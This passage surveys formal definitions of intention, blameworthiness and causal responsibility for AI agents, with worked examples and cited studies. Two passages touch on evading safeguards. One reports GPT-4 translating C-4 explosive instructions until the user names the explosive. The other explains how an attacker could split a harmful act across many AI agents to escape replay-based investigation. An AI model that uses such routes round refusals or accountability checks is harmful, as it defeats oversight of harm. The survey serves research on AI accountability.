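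### What utilities add

A test that uses utilities can handle a case that Pereira and Saptawijaya's test could not, in which terror bombing has an invasion planned as a backup. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the enemy would be terrorised without any bombing, so the air force would not need to bomb. It therefore intends the deaths, provided that it prefers bombing to invading. Awkwardly, the test also implies that if the air force thought the two equally good, it would intend nothing by bombing.

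The agent's utilities can also turn a side effect into an aim. In the ordinary trolley problem, the bystander would pull the lever whether or not the man on the side track was going to die, so he does not intend the death. But suppose this man is about to blow up ten other people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the bystander then intends both to kill him and to save the five, for the same reason that Louis intends both deaths. Under Pereira and Saptawijaya's test, with saving the five as the goal, the man's death would still be a side effect.

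### The choice of variables

In the Loop case, the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model this with separate variables for the hit, the man's death and the stopping of the trolley, where the hit determines the other two. If the man would be hit whatever the bystander did, the five would be safe and the bystander could leave the lever alone, so he intends the hit. If only the man's death were guaranteed, the five would still be in danger and the bystander would still pull the lever, so he does not intend the death. But if a single variable stands for both the hit and the death, guaranteeing the death also stops the trolley, so in this model the bystander intends to kill the man.

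One can see it as a defect that the verdict depends on how detailed the model is. The track and the bystander are the same in both models, yet the agent intends a killing in only one of them. A robber who shoots a guard needs the guard only to stop resisting, so under a sufficiently detailed model the robber would not intend the guard's death. A manufacturer defending its robot would have good reason to prefer a detailed model.

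Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention, like causation and blameworthiness, depends on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right. They suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. On this view, the variables help describe how the agent sees the situation, and whoever accuses the agent of an intention has to state and defend that description.

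This is a reasonable demand when engineers wrote the agent's model, because an investigator can look up the variables. The demand doesn't help with the robber, who can surely imagine the guard surviving. But he still intends to shoot the guard, and being shot is a harm in itself. If a rule against intended harm counts the injury as well as the death, it can condemn both the robber and the bystander in Loop under either model. The choice of variables then affects which harm the agent intended more than whether it intended any.

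Another of their examples is harder to defend. A student values good grades at 10 and the job they will get her at another 10, and the effort of studying subtracts 1. If good grades were guaranteed whether or not she studied, she would get the job too, so she would stop studying. Guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to make her stop, so under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. She would then stop studying if both the accomplishment and the job were guaranteed, but not if only one of them was, so she intends both. They could see that a variable was missing because they already knew the right answer, but a program using the definition would not have that answer to check against.

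### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but find two faults in the part about intending to bring about an outcome. They imagine a recommender system that gains utility whenever its user watches something. It can match the user's taste for comedy or drama, or show addictive content that the user will watch regardless of taste. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest utility. Under the definition, the system intends this outcome because it is the best one possible, even though the system cannot make anybody fall asleep. The definition also implies that the system does not intend the ordinary watching it causes.

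Ward and colleagues correct both faults by settling an outcome only in particular background situations and requiring the set of those situations to be minimal as well. This excludes the nights when the user falls asleep, because the system's choice makes no difference on those nights. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

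Whether the agent intended an outcome depends on the agent's own model. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man drives off to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, so on both accounts he did not intend this death.

### Testing trained agents

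Some older AI programs stored their intentions explicitly, so an investigator could read them in the code. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, points out that agents trained by machine learning contain no such record, even though knowing whether a harm was intentional, negligent or accidental would help settle who is accountable.

Ward and colleagues therefore define a behavioural version of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its strategy when somebody guarantees that outcome. They prove that this matches their original definition if the agent finds the best strategy under every possible intervention and prefers one strategy to another only when it is strictly better. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward's approach but applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for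 the system's architecture. One way to test for intention is then to ask the builders why they chose that architecture.

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers placed it directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent carried on to the right-hand end. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's strategy, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed its strategy, which by the same test means it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues could not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin because there are too many, so the first result strictly shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

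Ward and colleagues also try the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It drops hints, stops when the user has mentioned a banana, and continues when the user mentions an apple instead.

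In the last example, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, like the man who ran over his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real.

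On either explanation, the weakness is that a sentence added to a prompt, unlike an intervention in a causal model, can change what the language model recognises and tries to do, as well as the fact in question. The ambulance example may have the same weakness. These demonstrations also compare single replies, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

### Varying a recorded run

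Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from a recording of what the agent did. They do not settle the outcome in advance. Instead, they compare the agent's strategy with the strategies that would have made the outcome most and least likely. If those strategies give the outcome probabilities P<sub>max</sub> and P<sub>min</sub>, and the agent's own strategy gives it P, they define two measures:

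- The scope of agency is P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>, the influence that the agent had over the outcome.
- The intention quotient is (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>). It is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the outcome about and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid it.

Their case study is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They average the quotient and the scope of agency over the run, weighting the quotient towards moments when the car had more influence. They find evidence of intention if the quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence against it if the quotient is at most 0.25, but only when the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The recorded run has a quotient of 0.73, but its scope of agency is only 0.18 because the car could do little to avoid the collision or make it more likely.

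The program therefore generates counterfactual scenarios. It varies where the road is slippery and how slippery it is, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. It adds five new runs at a time until there is enough evidence or it reaches a limit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested three driving programs this way.

| Driving program | Runs examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
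|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The extra scenarios separate programs that look almost alike in the original run. But a high quotient does not distinguish a car that wants to hit the pedestrian from one that is in a hurry and doesn't care, since both may drive fast towards the crosswalk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's question would distinguish them, because if the collision were going to happen anyway, the first car would no longer have a reason to speed but the second still would. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method does not reveal what the agent believes. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment, which is often unavailable.

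### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that some of an AI's beliefs would remain hidden from people observing its behaviour, even if the AI always chose what its internal causal model rated best and that model correctly predicted the effects of every decision in the environment where they observed it.

In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. Two different internal models fit all the observations equally well. Suppose the patients take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. According to one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of patients and the second in 80%. According to the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which model it had learned, and nobody could predict that choice from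 its past behaviour.

They then define an AI as intending to be fair if its model predicts the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with that intention, so nobody could prove from behaviour alone that the AI intended to be unfair. Nor could anyone prove that it was even close to fair.

Observers can narrow down what the AI believes about harm more easily, but they still cannot determine it exactly. In the two wards compared earlier, a call lowers the overall risk of a fall equally, but it would have saved 7% of all patients in the first ward and 10% in the second. A robot's record of calls and falls could therefore look the same whichever ward it believed it was in.

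These theorems mainly weaken attempts to establish intention from an incident log alone, since the log may fit several sets of beliefs. They do not refute Ward and colleagues' method, which concerns an agent's reasons for acting and lets the investigator intervene. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing an AI in several altered environments narrows down what it might do in a new one.

### The care-robot case

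Suppose the robot stayed silent because it gave more weight to keeping the ward asleep than to reducing the risk of a fall by 0.07. If calling could not change what happened to the patient, it would only wake the ward, so the robot would still stay silent. It therefore does not intend the injury. If the ward would stay asleep either way, the robot would lose nothing by calling and would call, so it does intend to keep the ward asleep.

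## Blame measured by how much another act would have lowered the risk

A careless driver can deserve blame for an injury he did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define blameworthiness separately from intention. They measure the degree of blameworthiness as a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much another act would have lowered the risk and how burdensome that act would have been for the agent.

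### The definition

Suppose an agent performs act a and could have performed a′ instead. Delta is the amount by which a′ would have lowered the probability of the harm:

delta = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

To find P(harm if a), one intervenes to set the act to a in every background situation the agent considers possible, then adds up the probabilities of those in which the harm follows. If a′ would have made the harm more likely, delta is zero and the agent is not to blame for choosing a over a′.

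The definition also takes account of cost. C(a), the expected cost of a, is the utility that the agent can expect to lose through whatever makes the act hard to perform, such as effort, time, danger or distress. Whoever builds the model decides which variables count as costs. One then multiplies delta by a discount:

discount = (N − max(C(a′) − C(a), 0)) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any act open to the agent, and it controls how much costs matter. As N grows, the discount approaches 1 and costs cease to matter. If a′ costs no more than a, the discount is exactly 1. (C and N here have nothing to do with the variables C and N in the care-robot equations.)

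The degree of blameworthiness of an act a relative to an alternative a′ is delta multiplied by the discount. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the harm is the highest of these values across all alternatives in the option set.

### The lever and Bob

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. He does not pull it. For the sixth death, delta is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and this is also his degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever is no more burdensome than doing nothing. For each of the other five deaths, delta is 1 − 1 = 0, because pulling the lever would not have lowered the risk.

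The degree of blame depends on which outcome the accuser names. It is 0.8 for "all six die" but 0 for "at least one person dies", because someone would have died either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this fits legal practice, in which a prosecutor has to decide which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

Their other example concerns Bob, who could have saved Tom by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Delta is 1, the highest possible value, yet few people would blame Bob. If dying has a cost of 100 and N is 101, delta is multiplied by 1/101, and Bob's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.01. If N were 1,000, it would be 0.9. The formula therefore excuses Bob only if somebody chooses an N close to the cost of his death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice is partly subjective. An N of 101 would not also excuse Bob for refusing a small sacrifice, since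 a cost of 1 would reduce his blame by only 1%. But they expect N to vary between situations, so a judge could use a different value for each case.

Taking the highest value over all the alternatives means an agent can't reduce its blame by pointing only to the hardest one. If Bob also had a rope that would have saved Tom half the time without any sacrifice on his part, his degree of blame would be 0.5 relative to throwing the rope and 0.01 relative to dying, so 0.5 overall.

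### The care-robot case

The robot's silence left the patient with a 0.1 risk of a fall, and a call would have lowered this to 0.03, so delta is 0.07. Suppose that waking the ward has a cost of 2, silence has a cost of 0 and N is 10. The discount factor is then 8/10, and the robot's degree of blameworthiness for the injury is 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.056. It would be 0.023 with N = 3 and 0.069 with N = 100.

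This is far below the backward-looking figure of 0.7, the probability that a call would have prevented the fall that happened. That figure takes the fall as given, but when the robot made its choice, the chance of a fall was only 0.1. Delta is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the discount lowers the result further. Delta can also stay the same while the backward-looking figure changes. In the second ward described earlier, where the alarm itself makes some patients fall, the backward-looking figure is 1, but delta is still 0.07 because it subtracts the falls that calls would cause.

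An investigator can use the 0.7 to help decide whether the silence caused this patient's injury, which may matter for compensation. The 0.056 is for judging the robot's choice, and it would be the same if the patient had got up safely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe causation as purely retrospective and blameworthiness as purely prospective, and they expect artificial agents to use the prospective notions most.

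Even so, 0.056 looks low on a scale that ends at 1. Delta can never exceed the risk the agent took, so somebody who takes a small risk for a bad reason gets a low score even if the act kills someone. Suppose a driver raises the chance of killing a pedestrian on one trip from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 by reading messages. His degree of blameworthiness is about 0.0001. Such numbers are more useful for comparing acts, or for adding up risks over many occasions, than as fractions of full blame. For example, over a thousand nights like this one, the expected number of falls is 70 higher with a robot that stays silent than with one that always calls.

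### Blame for the better act

The formula has no term for how bad the harm is. The robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.056 whether the fall bruises the patient or kills him, unless somebody chooses a different N for graver harms. The degree can also be positive when the agent chose the better act. If the injury has a badness of 20, silence has an expected badness of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while a call has 2 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.6. Silence is then the better choice by expected utility, but the robot is still blameworthy for the injury to degree 0.056.

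Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for the trolley problem, where the bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy, in their sense, for the death of the man on the side track. They concede that other people might prefer to call the bystander responsible rather than blameworthy. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, go further and say that the notion matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". A court or a manufacturer therefore could not set a penalty from this number alone. It would also have to know whether the act was justified and what the agent intended, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to combine blameworthiness with intention.

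They also admit that agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities, and that people will disagree about which ones a reasonable person would have. (The probabilities can be those the agent ought to have had instead of its own.) One option they suggest is to use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the hospital knew only that a nurse is free with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, delta would lie between 0.05 and 0.09, and the robot's degree of blame between 0.04 and 0.072.

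### The fishermen

Blame is harder to assign when many agents produce a harm together. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, some fishermen share a stock of fish that will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. They all overfish, and the stock collapses. A fisherman who had good reason to think the others would overfish could not expect his restraint to change anything, so his degree of blameworthiness is low.

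An agent's degree of blame can be very low on this measure. Suppose there are ten fishermen, the stock survives if at most two overfish, and each man thinks that each of the others will overfish with probability 0.9, independently. His own catch matters only if exactly two of the other nine overfish, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. His degree of blame is therefore far below the tenth he would bear if the blame were split equally. If he had thought each of the others would overfish with probability 0.2, his degree would have been about 0.3 before any discount, so his low opinion of the others reduces his blame.

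Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that one can treat the fishermen as a single agent. Together they could have limited their catch and saved the stock, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. To divide this blame among the members, they suggest the measure in Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, under which an agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + k) if k other acts would have to change before its own act made a difference. Each of the ten fishermen would have a responsibility of 1/8, because seven others would have to hold back first.

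The reply restores the blame, but it depends on the group having had a choice. That assumption is reasonable for a fishing cooperative that holds meetings. Ten strangers with no way to reach an agreement could not have chosen a joint act in the same sense, and the definition gives no criterion for when a collection of agents counts as a group.

The same problem arises with groups of AI agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating harm done by such groups, replays a recorded incident with one agent suppressed and estimates the probability that this would have averted the harm. Because the replay starts from an incident that ended in harm, this figure corresponds to the robot's 0.7, not to delta. If several agents were each ready to do the same damage, suppressing any one of them changes almost nothing, so an attacker could spread an act over many agents to make each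 look harmless. *HANSARD* therefore also compares the effect of removing the whole group with the effect of removing its members one at a time. A large gap indicates that the combination produced the harm, but it does not measure each agent's share.

*AUDITA* (2026) also uses replays, along with Chockler and Halpern's measure. Its causal model includes variables for messages that an agent had a duty to send but did not, so it could represent a robot's failure to call a nurse. When the AI agents' responses vary between runs, it repeats the replay and reports a confidence interval for the reduction in risk.

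Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide differences in probability directly among agents. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and either car could have prevented the crash by stopping. The first car would have lowered the risk by 0.8 by braking alone, and by 0.48 if the second car had also braked. Mu and Najib average these to give the first car a responsibility of 0.64, and the same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the amount by which the two cars together could have lowered the risk. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

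### Learning the probabilities from data

In all these examples, somebody supplied the probabilities and costs by hand. Hammond and Belle's *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes an early attempt to learn them from records of decisions. Their program learns how often each act and outcome occurs in each set of circumstances and then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

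Calculating delta from frequencies requires assuming that the records include everything that directly influenced the choice of act. Suppose robots usually call when a patient is frail, but the records do not mention frailty. Falls might then be more common after calls than after silence, and the program would assign no blame for silence.

Hammond and Belle also infer utilities, assuming that people choose an act more often if they expect more utility from it. One of their datasets came from a game in which over a thousand people managed virtual workers. The data showed no clear relation between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result. Hammond and Belle keep the assumption and suggest several explanations for this finding, such as that players misreported their strategies.

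In another test, Hammond and Belle collected 360 answers in a small survey about trolley problems. Respondents could do nothing, throw a switch that works with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, which works with probability 0.8, or jump in front of it themselves and save everyone else. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, throwing the switch correctly gets a blame score of 0 for the deaths of the five when compared with doing nothing, but 0.307 when compared with all the options. Pushing would have lowered the risk to the five by only another 0.2, so the score seems to reflect blame for not jumping, a kind of sacrifice that Bob could refuse almost without blame. This is probably because Hammond and Belle calculate an act's cost from all its outcomes, so the lives saved by jumping lower its cost.

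Other scores are easier to accept. When the chance that the agent's family is on the side track rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for killing them by throwing the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. The blame for letting a hundred people on the main track die falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them is now more likely to kill the family. Hammond and Belle checked only that scores were zero where they expected zero and moved in the direction they expected. They did not ask people how much blame the agents deserved.

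### Humans and AI systems deciding together

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the definition to an organisation's choice between having people make every decision and having an AI system decide when it is confident and pass uncertain cases to a person. Delta is how much using AI increases the probability of a wrong decision, and the savings from using it provide the discount.

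One paper calls a mistake avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable if they would have. In a case study on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, the mistakes fell into three groups.

| Mistake | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI passed the case on | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, and the AI decided alone | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
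| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |

The 83 mistakes resemble the night when every nurse was busy, because asking for help would have changed nothing. But Qi and colleagues expect the AI always to consider that a person might help, so the human is responsible for only 2 of the 158 mistakes. No doctor took part in the study; a stronger neural network stood in for the human and a weaker one for the AI. The study therefore demonstrates the classification but doesn't show how blame would be divided in a hospital.

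The overall scores are further from the definition. Qi and colleagues take the degree of blameworthiness in the X-ray study to be the fall in the F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.896 to 0.831. In another case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people marking school essays. The resulting marks agreed with the official ones at 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so Qi and colleagues report a degree of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. Neither figure is a difference between two probabilities of a mistake, and neither includes the discount for savings. The count of avoidable mistakes shows that 73 of the 158 mistakes, or 46%, would not have happened without the AI. This percentage corresponds to the robot's 0.7, but it is not delta, because calculating delta also requires subtracting the mistakes that the human would have made and the AI did not.

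### Computational cost

Once a program has a list of the possible situations and their probabilities, it can compute the degree of blameworthiness quickly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time grows only polynomially with the number of situations and acts. But the list can be very long, because every yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Hammond and Belle's trolley model has 23 such variables and so over 8 million combinations. Their program can still handle the model because logical constraints, such as that nobody can be on both tracks, rule out all but 180 of them.

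Where constraints do not help, a program can estimate delta by simulation. If it simulated 10,000 nights in which the care robot stays silent and 10,000 in which it calls, its estimate would fall within about 0.007 of the true value of 0.07 95% of the time.

A full judgement of responsibility also requires working out whether the act caused the harm, which is much harder. Under Halpern's definition of causation, a program has to search for a set of facts to hold fixed that shows the harm depended on the act, and the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, show that a program can determine causation and Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame in polynomial time for many team plans. For models too large for an exhaustive search, Urbaniak, Witty and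 colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use random sampling instead and average the results into a graded score. Their method can miss a cause whose influence appears only when a rare combination of facts is held fixed.

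## Blame for causing a harm that should have been foreseen

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not depend on whether the act caused any harm. On a causal account, an agent is responsible for an injury only if it caused the injury and could have foreseen it.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give three conditions for this kind of responsibility. The agent must have chosen autonomously, its conduct must have been a causal factor in the outcome, and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adapts their theory to machines. He assumes that an AI system controls what it does whenever its program runs correctly, and concentrates on causation and awareness. An agent is aware, in his sense, only if it believed that it could avoid responsibility for the outcome by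 doing something else.

Beckers treats responsibility as necessary for blame. Whether a responsible agent deserves blame depends on how bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. He sets aside cases of responsibility without causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship.

### Suzy and Billy

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Most people would say that only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. By the but-for test, neither throw was a cause, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still uses Suzy and Billy as the standard example.

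Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of actual causation for such cases. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, an event or combination of events caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The events and the outcome all happened.
- The outcome would not have happened if the events had been different and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had. (This set can be empty.)
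- No smaller part of the combination meets the second condition.

If the set of other variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) applies the definition to the bottle using three equations. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. In fact, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. To show the same for Billy, we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, but her rock hit, and the definition allows us to hold only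 actual facts fixed.

The equations need separate variables for throwing and hitting. If the model included only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy would play identical roles, and no definition could distinguish them. The modified definition, unlike the original, does not let one suppose that Billy had not thrown when in fact he had.

Halpern and Pass use an example about loans to defend holding facts fixed, which can look like a trick for getting the right answer about bottles. Suppose a person's gender affects a bank's loan decision both through the person's salary and through how reliable the bank thinks the person is. Someone who considers salary a legitimate basis for the decision may want to know how much gender matters through salary alone. To find out, they hold the bank's opinion of the person's reliability fixed and suppose that the person's gender was different.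 The definition of causation uses the same operation.

A causal account treats Suzy and Billy differently even though they threw equally well and with the same purpose. In Beckers's version, two assassins shoot at a victim, who collapses when the first bullet hits, so the second misses. Beckers holds that the second assassin is not responsible for the death but that his act is still blameworthy. On this account, people can therefore be blamed for what they tried to do, as long as this isn't called responsibility for the result.

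### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Braham and van Hees use a different test of causation, the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which Richard Wright developed for tort law. An event caused an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that together guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the set would not guarantee it alone.

Suppose the two assassins' bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither shot passes the but-for test. But a set containing only the first assassin's shot guarantees the death, and removing the shot leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing. His shot is therefore a cause, and so is the other assassin's. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result less directly. Neither shot meets its second condition alone, but the two together do, so each is part of a cause. Halpern suggests counting such parts as causes.

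In Beckers's formal version, a set of facts is sufficient only if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. Suzy's throw is not sufficient for the bottle to shatter, since an intervention could make her rock miss. The rock hitting the bottle is sufficient for it to shatter, and the throw is sufficient for the hit. Beckers therefore lets causes form chains, in which each event is a NESS cause of the next. Braham and van Hees's theory, as he translates it, cannot represent such chains because it connects people's strategies directly to outcomes.

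Once we allow chains, however, the test counts too many things as causes. Suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing guaranteed that her rock didn't hit. That fact, together with Billy's throw, guaranteed that his rock hit, which guaranteed that the bottle would shatter. Each link passes the NESS test, so Suzy's not throwing counts as a cause of the bottle shattering.

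Beckers describes the same absurdity with the assassins. The first assassin does not fire, and the second kills the victim. If the first mistakenly believed he was holding a flare gun, and that firing it would have warned the victim to duck, he would also meet the condition on awareness. He would then be responsible for the death, although firing would only have killed the victim sooner.

To exclude such cases, Beckers uses the CNESS test, which he introduced in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). It adds the requirement that the agent had an alternative that would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along the same chain, or along a chain made up of some of the same variables.

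The table shows how this works for Suzy.

| What Suzy does | Chain from her act to the broken bottle |
|---|---|
| Throws | Suzy's throw, Suzy's hit, bottle |
| Does not throw | Suzy's throw, Suzy's hit, Billy's hit, bottle |

Each chain lists variables. "Suzy's hit", for example, is the variable for whether her rock hits. If Suzy doesn't throw, the chain for her alternative, throwing, uses only variables that are also in the longer chain for not throwing, so not throwing fails the CNESS test. If she does throw, her alternative leads to the broken bottle only through an additional variable, Billy's hit, so her throw passes. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result in both cases.

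### The loader and the obedient gang

Beckers prefers CNESS to the Halpern-Pearl definition because of two other cases. In the first, which he adapts from Halpern and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, but B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl agree that A's loading was not a cause of the death, since nobody fired that gun.

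Beckers then supposes that C shoots only if B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so A's loading and B's failure to pull the trigger together meet the three conditions. A's loading is therefore part of a cause of the prisoner's death, even though C's gun killed him. Under CNESS, the loading is not a cause, because it could contribute to a sufficient set only if B also fired.

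If being part of a cause were not enough for responsibility, neither of the assassins who shot simultaneously would be responsible, since each shot was also only part of a cause. A defender of the Halpern-Pearl definition therefore needs some other way to distinguish the loader from the assassins.

The second case comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one bullet would have been fatal. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the leader alone is a cause. If he had acted differently, nobody would have fired, but if one follower had held back, the victim would still have died. Combining the follower's act with the leader's doesn't make the follower a cause, because the leader's act meets the second condition on its own. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

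This objection is weaker than it looks because it uses a single variable for the leader's order and the leader's shot. Suppose there is one follower, and the model has separate variables for the order, the leader's shot and the follower's shot. The order is still a cause by itself. But the two shots now form a second cause, since the victim would have lived if neither man had fired, and changing either shot alone would not have saved him. The follower's shot is therefore part of a cause. Giving the order and firing the shot are different events, so the model that separates them seems better. The loader case can't be fixed this easily.

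Neither case affects the degree of blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that one could replace the Halpern-Pearl definition with another counterfactual definition of causation without changing their other definitions.

### What the agent must have been aware of

An agent may cause a harm that it had no reason to expect. A hotel guest who turns on a light and starts a short circuit is not responsible for it. Causal accounts therefore need a condition on awareness. The two obvious candidates both compare the act with an alternative, using the agent's own probabilities.

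In Beckers's translation, Braham and van Hees require that some alternative would have been less likely to cause the harm. He interprets Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner as requiring instead that some alternative would have made the harm itself less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define moral responsibility, so Beckers constructs a definition from their accounts of causation and blameworthiness.

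The two conditions usually agree, but Beckers gives an example in which they do not. A bomb has three detonators and two switches, and two assassins control one switch each. The first detonator fires if only the first switch is on, and the second fires if only the second switch is on. The third fires whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his partner will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second switch, which makes the explosion certain. His partner leaves the first switch off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

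| Second assassin's choice | If the first switch is on (0.6) | If the first switch is off (0.4) | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | Explosion, not caused by his choice | Explosion, caused by his choice | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | Explosion, caused by his choice | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Surprisingly, he causes an explosion by leaving his switch off. The first and third detonators then both fire. The first would not have fired if he had turned his switch on, so his choice helped produce an overdetermined explosion.

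He chose the act that was less likely to cause the explosion when he turned his switch on. Braham and van Hees's condition therefore excuses him, even though he knowingly raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 and caused it. Beckers concludes that the probability of the harm should take priority over the probability of causing it.

Beckers checks the example under three definitions of causation (NESS, CNESS and Halpern-Pearl), and all three give the probabilities in the table. A defender of Braham and van Hees could still object to counting the idle switch as a cause, since the bomb would have exploded without the first detonator. The fault may then lie with the definition of causation rather than the condition on awareness, but the defender would have to supply another definition.

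The probability of the harm cannot be the only consideration, however. In a firing squad of ten trained soldiers, each may be certain that the others will shoot. Holding fire would then not make the prisoner's death less likely, so none of them is responsible under the condition that Beckers attributes to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could treat the squad as a single agent, as they do with the fishermen, but they would then be judging a joint choice instead of each soldier's decision to fire.

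Beckers therefore combines the two conditions. An agent that caused a harm is responsible for it if some alternative meets either of these:

- The alternative would have made the harm less likely.
- The alternative would have left the harm equally likely, but would have been less likely to cause it.

The second assassin meets the first condition and each soldier meets the second.

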